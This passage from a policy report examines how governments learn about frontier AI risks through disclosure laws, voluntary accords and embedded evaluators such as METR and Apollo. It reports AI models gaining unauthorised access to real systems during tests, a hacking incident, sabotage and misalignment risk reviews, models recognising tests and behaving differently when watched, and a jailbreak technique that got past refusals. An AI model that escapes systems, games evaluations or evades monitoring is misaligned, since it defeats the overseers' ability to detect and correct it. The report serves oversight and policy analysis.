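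They also said that a government needs secure storage, technical understanding, legal power to respond, and enough independence to act impartially before it can use such reports. Many states would not meet the first two requirements. That is a reasonable argument against sending every report to every government, although it also suits the countries that already have the information.

### When the reports should arrive

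A developer can report before it trains a model, during training, before its own staff use the model, or before release. Early reports are mostly useful for estimating how soon a danger will come, and later ones for determining whether it is real.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". They also promised to share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, what they could not safely publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what a company could report before a large training run:

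- when training will start and end, and how much training compute it will use
- what the data contain, for example biological sequences
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will come near a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and what powers it
- how the company will protect the model from thieves and saboteurs
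- who will test the model, and with how much time and support

With this notice, testers can have staff ready when training ends, and governments don't have to learn about a powerful model from a company's blog. Belfield also points out that the length of the training run, the compute, the amount of data and the expected ability should be consistent with each other, so a mismatch gives officials a reason to ask questions.

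The compute figure shows how such a check would work. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The run would use

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

This cluster would pass 10^26, the level at which the American state laws begin to apply, in about 29 days. If the developer also expected to stay under that level, one of its figures would be wrong. The arithmetic can reveal careless or inconsistent figures, but not a developer that falsifies all of them consistently or leaves out a second cluster.

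Companies object that disclosing a training run's start date and compute would reveal their launch plans and costs to rivals. Belfield would let them give sensitive details only to governments, which should avoid the competition-law problems of a private exchange between rivals. Belfield answers the worry that naming a site invites attack by arguing that the largest clusters are increasingly obvious, since the gas turbines beside them are visible by satellite. The paperwork would cost little compared with the training run because the companies already have the information.

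Predictions made before training can be wrong, so a government would also want to be told during training if a model turned out more capable than expected. The closest rule in current law is in the EU's AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 operations. Since companies plan their computing in advance, that notice can come before training ends.

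Internal use is the easiest stage to miss. A company can use a new model for its own coding and research long before releasing it, and a model can do damage even earlier. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four break-ins by Claude models during testing. Under the three state laws, a large developer sends officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An earlier version of California's bill would have made those assessments public.

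The state laws also require a public report on each new model, but the developer may publish it at the moment of release. Customers can then read it before they buy, but a government would get no advance warning to prepare its hospitals or banks.

### What the laws and voluntary schemes require

Eight channels now carry information out of AI companies, or soon will. The table compares them as of December 2026. The entries for New York and Illinois are based on the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

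| Channel | What the developer provides | Who receives it | Deadline | Largest penalty | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports, internal-use summaries | Public for the first two; Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Incident and internal-use reports; trade secrets |
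| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership | Public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 | $1 million, then $3 million | Much the same |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Public; emergency management agency and attorney general | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 | $1 million, then $3 million | The same, plus the full audit report |
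| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Technical documents, risk assessments, incident reports, public summary of training data | Mainly the Commission's AI Office | Incidents: 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Trade secrets and most of the risk assessment |
| China's filing rules | Security assessment, data sources, test results | Cyberspace Administration of China | Before public launch | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Most of the filing |
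| OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework | Answers to a questionnaire on risk practices | Public | Yearly update | None | Whatever the company leaves out |
| US pre-release review | Access to the model | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release | None | The testing, which is classified |
| White House Accord | Nothing outside the company, except what its auditor sees | A committee of the company's board | None | None | Everything |

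The three state laws share most of their wording, including their central weakness. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A "critical safety incident" is harm from such a risk; theft of, tampering with, or loss of control over a model, if it leads to injury or death; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

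Because the Hugging Face attack did so little harm, it would probably not have met the parts of the definition that require injury or catastrophe, and OpenAI could have argued that the part about deception didn't apply to models attempting an exercise. So California law may not have required a report of the incident that did most to bring AI safety before the Security Council. Kolt and colleagues had included near misses because they are the evidence a negotiator needs most, though a legislator can defend the narrow definition on the grounds that an office receiving reports of every small malfunction would soon stop reading them.

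New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much tighter than California's, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls it a marked departure. The deadline runs from when the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by continuing to investigate. New York's office can also write rules requiring further reports, such as reports on what a company learned after an incident, which makes the law easier to expand than California's.

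The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework and assess internal use. For them, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. The maximum fine had been $10 million, according to the California Legislature analysis. Under the EU Act, a developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million.

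Akerman, a law firm, observed that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois added one, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats it as part of a wider shift from self-reporting to independent verification. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the copy that goes to the state contains the developer's redactions, so Illinois officials may know less than the auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form. That should make it easier to compare developers' claims.

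The EU collects more information from AI companies than any American state does. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

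The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. It asks for a detailed report on each model by the time of release and sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The main gap is again internal use, because the Act largely concerns models that developers put on the European market.

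China's rules are older and have a different purpose. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company describes its training data and tests the model against large sets of questions, many about politically forbidden or discriminatory content. These filings give the Chinese government a detailed view of domestic models before launch, which the US government lacks. But the filings were not designed to measure whether a model can escape control, and they do not cover models used only internally.

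Companies choose whether to take part in the Hiroshima framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025 to track the G7's code of conduct. Twenty organisations had answered its questionnaire by that summer. They all answer the same questions, so a Japanese official can compare a Japanese firm with an American one. The answers describe general practices and contain few results for particular models.

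### The American review and the White House Accord

President Biden's order on *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025.

Trump signed the replacement 17 months later, on 2 June 2026 (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The order asked officials to design a process for developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. The White House withdrew an earlier version amid concern that it could make American companies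 less competitive (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

The National Security Agency runs the classified tests at the centre of the process. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order builds significant machinery for a process that is voluntary in form. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order disclaims any power to require licences or permits. Goryachev's *White House AI Safety Framework*, a consultant's blog, reports that Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were participating by early August.

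For a negotiator, this review is the best of the American channels but also the most frustrating. Government testers get access to the model itself before its public release, which is more informative than any written summary. But the tests are for cyber abilities, so they help little with biological weapons or loss of control, and officials must get the results declassified before using them abroad.

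The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it with Trump, who had just ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
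2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and compared it to a constitution. He was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

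Under the four layers, warnings go no further than the company's board, and no information is sent to a government. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, adds that the signatories already followed several of the recommendations and that such controls had failed in the Hugging Face attack.

The accord still has some merit. Companies that disagree sharply about regulation signed the same text, and directors who receive a written warning will find it hard to claim later that they did not know. The auditors' reports will also already exist if a future law requires companies to hand them over. The accord mentions that possibility but does not promise it. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

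### Passing the information to another government

Most of these channels were built for domestic regulators, and their rules on sharing information vary widely, so a negotiator may learn something alarming and be unable to tell the other side.

California may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, appropriate state agencies and the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security. California's law does not mention foreign governments. The Illinois General Assembly used nearly the same list of recipients. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which might include a British or Japanese agency, though no court has yet decided this. The US Constitution also bars states from making agreements with a foreign power without Congress's consent. In practice, a report filed in California would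 probably reach the British government only through the US federal government, if at all.

It is a crime for federal officials to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and they can share classified results only with governments cleared to receive them. Those governments are mostly allies, so China, the government whose reaction would matter most, is the least likely to see the evidence.

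The EU has the clearest rule on sharing companies' confidential information with other governments. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange it, where necessary, with regulators in non-EU countries with which they have arrangements guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. An official who wants to use European filings in a negotiation should therefore get such an arrangement in place long before the talks begin.

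China's generative AI rules require officials to keep commercial secrets confidential and make no provision for sharing filings abroad. Its Data Security Law also forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without government approval. An American developer, by contrast, can usually brief a foreign government directly unless the material is classified or under export control. The Seoul promise encouraged companies to share information with their home governments, but it did not stop them from sharing it with other governments.

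States that rely on public documents will soon have slightly more to read. California will add a yearly summary of incidents, with names removed, starting in 2027. New York's starts in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. These will show how often developers report trouble, although a summary without names may be of little use to a government trying to decide whether one company's next model is dangerous. (Formal warnings between governments about incidents need a separate channel.)

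### When silence is bad news

Some economists would question whether governments need disclosure laws. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will voluntarily reveal the truth about their products.

Suppose that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0, the worst, to 1, the best. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free, and a regulator judges each one by the available evidence. If everyone stays silent, the regulator assumes that each developer scores the average, 0.5. A developer that scores 0.9 will then publish its proof, and so will everyone else above 0.5. The silent developers now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only the very worst has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling, and it lets the regulator infer that a developer that stays silent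 has the lowest score.

If nobody can check the claims, however, every developer would say it scores 1, and the regulator would learn nothing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such unverifiable "cheap talk" can still carry some information when the speaker and listener want similar things. A developer is therefore fairly believable when it warns its government about spies trying to steal a model, since both want to stop the theft, but less so when it says the model is safe to sell.

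Most of the conditions for unravelling do not hold for AI. For example, publishing proof of a dangerous result can hurt the developer, because it may reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. Suppose publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.2 on the same scale. A developer that scores 0.4 would then be left with 0.2. If every developer from 0 to 0.4 kept quiet, the regulator would also assume that a silent developer scores 0.2, so the bottom 40% do better by not publishing.

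The regulator also doesn't know who has evidence to hide. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a developer never ran the relevant test. Silence may now mean a bad result or no result. With the same even spread of scores, the worst third of the developers that did run the test can hide among those that didn't, even if proof is free. (If p is the chance that a developer has tested, the score below which it stays silent is t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p, which is one third when p is 0.75.)

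This is a reason to require the tests before worrying about the reports. The state laws only partly do this. They make a large developer summarise the assessments it carried out under a framework it writes itself. If the framework leaves out a test, there may be no result to summarise.

Unravelling also requires an audience that penalises companies for withholding information. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments, published in 2021, and found that people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information. Buyers of AI have a further reason not to penalise companies, since many of the worst harms would fall on other people. It is also unclear what counts as good news. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws will alarm a regulator but attract customers, so a company may advertise the ability and say little about the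 safeguards.

The laws in all three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. This makes some company claims more credible because lying is riskier, but a regulator can punish a lie only after discovering it, and the rule does not require a company to test for everything that might go wrong. Giving outside evaluators access would do more, because they could check the claims themselves. Until a rival government can rely on such checks, it may give no weight to even an honest American test report.

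### How developers have scored

Several research groups have graded companies on what they publish. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies in 2025 on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering data, computing, testing and the use of models. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though part of that fall reflects changes in the indicators and the companies included. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The developers of the best-known frontier models scored in the middle. They disclosed especially little about training data and compute, which a negotiator would need to know about, among other things, to judge how quickly models are improving.

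In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether they had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the Biden White House in 2023. They broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and looked for public evidence of each. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security without disclosing it. The researchers could count only what companies had made public, and most foreign governments are limited to the same information.

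Lily Stelling and colleagues compared 12 companies' safety frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore make up much of the shortfall by adopting each other's practices, and they could hardly tell a negotiator that those practices were impossible.

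The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies in December 2025. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to keep control of very powerful systems. The institute's campaigning may influence what it chooses to measure, though the academic studies also gave low marks.

These numbers measure openness and planning, so a high score doesn't show that a company's model is safer. IBM is far ahead on transparency, but the Security Council is worried about other companies' models. An official can use the numbers to see which questions developers routinely leave unanswered, and include those questions in the next law or raise them at the next meeting.

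### Signs that disclosure is failing

Vagueness is the most common sign of a weak framework. A framework may promise "appropriate" safeguards for a model that reaches a "significant" level of ability, without defining either word. An official can test such a promise by asking what the company would have to do to break it. If nobody can describe a breach, the document is of little use as evidence and even less use as a model for treaty language.

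Late reports are easier to spot. In March 2025, Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and published the safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its safety report in August. A delay of a few weeks matters because millions of people could be using the model by the time the report comes out.

An unreported internal model leaves less evidence than other omissions. If a company reports only on what it sells, its reports may omit its most capable system. The quarterly summaries help a little, and an official can also compare them with the other records. If a company makes large purchases of computing that no new product explains, or its own research suddenly advances, the official has reason to ask what its staff are using.

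Companies also change their commitments, often when they are about to become hard to keep. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge any such change. The clause is reasonable from a company's point of view, since holding back alone may achieve little, but other governments cannot rely much on a promise that depends on what the least careful competitor does.

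The state laws only partly address this. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but a developer that doesn't want to comply can rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

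## Checking what the companies report

A state can fine a developer for violating the developer's own safety framework only if someone discovers the violation, and the evidence is usually inside the company. A negotiator who wants to cite a developer's test results abroad also has to rely on the company, which chose the tests, ran them and wrote up the results. Outside reviewers can help in both cases, but how much they can establish depends on the information they can access.

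### Five levels of access

More access lets a reviewer establish more, but it usually comes with less freedom to publish.

| Kind of review | What the reviewer sees | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports only | System cards, frameworks, summaries | Whether the conclusions follow from the stated facts | Whether the facts are true or complete | The reviewer |
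| Test of a finished model | The version the public can use | What an ordinary user can get from it | What happened during training or inside the company | The reviewer |
| Test before release | A late version, often for days or weeks | Whether some dangerous abilities are present before the public has the model | The limit of its abilities; harm from earlier internal use | Reviewer and company, by agreement |
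| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, records and staff | Whether the company's private evidence supports its claims | Anything outside the agreed scope, or well hidden | The evaluator, subject to the company's redactions and delays |
| Government inspectors | Whatever the law lets them demand | Whether the company obeyed the law | Anything they lack the skill, staff or jurisdiction to examine | The government, within secrecy laws |

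Outsiders can test a finished model without the developer's cooperation if the developer has published the weights. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute, compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American models. When testers used a common technique for getting past refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Chinese officials could run similar tests themselves, but they might object that a rival government chose the tests and the models for comparison.

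Testing before release can give a government some warning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary is more credible than one by Anthropic alone, but readers can't tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

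Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing just before release is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company months earlier. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which investigates whether models work against their developers, wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument. But it is right that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

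Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are insufficient or the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike the evaluators, bank supervisors have legal authority, and the bank cannot make them leave. But bank supervisors normally keep their findings secret, so the public may learn more from an evaluator with no legal powers.

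### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

Several companies had already let METR examine their internal models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of employees. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or rivals. It wanted evaluators to see that information and share their reasoned conclusions. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access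 to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

On 16 November OpenAI followed with four agreements, which it set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models as they work.

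| Evaluator and company | Task | Who learns the results |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the company's risks, with continuing access | The public, after any redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Over four months, find out whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI could detect it | The public, in two reports, after any redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training that rewards success) | The public, after any redactions |
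| Transluce at OpenAI | Over six weeks, judge the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | The company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training by analysing the model's internal workings | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Software companies often ask security researchers for the same delay, which can protect users. But a government in the middle of negotiations might need to know about a problem before the company has fixed it.

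Apollo's terms, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. Without them, readers might not realise that a report omits the most important evidence.

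Altman had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) covers objections from AI safety researchers that the programme was much more restrictive. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators and was glad that OpenAI had acted without being forced to, but agreed that it had not kept Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. A short, limited project can still answer a specific question, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* proposes to do, but it is less useful for finding dangers that nobody thought to include in the scope.

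A month before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, though it accepts free use of the company's models. It has published criticism of Anthropic, which suggests that it is willing to displease the company, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

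Preparing for outside review can reveal problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth in August while assembling transcripts for METR, because the original search had missed a set of tests with internet access. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Careless testing can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, since all four incidents happened in tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

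### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's claims for a year before METR staff began working inside the company. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on whether Claude might sabotage its developer. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research. METR then published a second version of its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make.

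In its next report, the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. It also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

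METR reviewed that rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and did not yet have employee-like access. They described their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

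A foreign negotiator could infer that three informed outsiders had read the internal report and still thought catastrophe unlikely in July, but not that the models were aligned or that the next ones would be safe. Low ability is less reassuring as models improve, so a review of the July models is weak evidence about those of December. METR also did not retest the models to check the facts in Anthropic's report.

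The November assessment was much more thorough. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves governments less time to respond. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

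METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but was very uncertain.

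Anthropic had published a more reassuring account in August, describing the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. The company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close to a doubling the company thought it was.

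That line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the company might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

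METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

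A foreign negotiator can reasonably conclude from the public text that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, since nearly every version of the estimate shows this. Its size and cause are much less certain, and an outsider cannot repeat the full analysis. The assessment also doesn't show whether other companies have sped up as much. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

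The redactions are especially awkward for talks with China, because the evidence most likely to convince Chinese officials that AI research is accelerating could also help Chinese developers accelerate their own. Anthropic therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold that evidence, but Chinese officials can then reasonably discount what it does publish.

### What a clean test result supports

Even with full access, an evaluator can run only a limited number of tests. Suppose that a model faces 50 independent trials and produces no dangerous outcome. If the chance of a dangerous outcome in each trial is p, the chance of 50 clean results is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

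p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058, or about 6%.

The result is therefore compatible with a model that behaves dangerously in one trial out of 20. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a rough upper bound on the rate of dangerous behavior. A bound of 1% requires about 300 clean trials, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

Rare failures can matter a great deal when people use a model millions of times. If a model produced a dangerous outcome in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, a set of 50 trials would show none 95% of the time. The same model would produce about a thousand dangerous outcomes in a million similar tasks.

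The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If an evaluator runs five scenarios ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 50 trials contain only as much information as five. The upper bound is then about 45%. An official should ask how many different scenarios the evaluator tried, as well as how many times the test was run.

A test that finds a dangerous capability is easier to interpret than one that finds none, because a single confirmed success shows that the model has the capability. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could take over a well-protected network, but it did show that the model could carry out a long attack.

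### Hidden abilities and recognised tests

A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the tester did not bring the ability out. Evaluators call bringing out a model's abilities elicitation, which includes giving the model clear instructions, suitable tools, and enough time and attempts. A determined attacker might spend months on this, while a tester may have only days. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's complaint in 2025 that it had too little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. METR expected more effort would have produced higher scores.

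Weak elicitation can make the upper bound far too low. If a tester's methods bring out only one in five of the dangerous outcomes a skilled attacker would, 50 clean trials are compatible with the attacker succeeding up to 29% of the time, rather than 6%. Nobody knows the real fraction, so an evaluator should at least report how much effort the testers made and whether scores were still rising when they stopped.

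The tests may also be too easy, and a threshold that depends on a test is of little use once every new model gets nearly full marks. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the tests alone. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made mistakes in interpreting instructions and choosing priorities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

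Another problem is that a model might behave well because it recognises a test, for example from an artificial scenario, and behave differently in ordinary use. Apollo's work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. If a model recognised four out of five tests and always behaved well in those, the bound on its rate of dangerous behaviour elsewhere would again rise from 6% to 29%. If it recognised every test, a clean result would provide no information about its ordinary behaviour.

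Evaluators can make tests more realistic, study the model's written reasoning and internal activity, and compare its test behaviour with records of ordinary use. Those records are generally available only inside the company, which is one of the best arguments for embedded evaluators. Apollo's project includes searching for attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal use of its models.

### The British and American institutes

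Governments have their own testers too. Britain set up its institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and the United States announced its equivalent, now CAISI, the same month. The British institute is part of a government department, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither can legally compel a company to hand over a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in August 2024.

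Companies have still given the two institutes useful access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors, including both institutes, early checkpoints of o3 (copies saved during its development) and the final release candidates. In 2025 CAISI also found two security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

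The institutes decide what to publish, but they have reasons to hold some findings back. A detailed report might help attackers, and a company that feels mistreated can stop cooperating.

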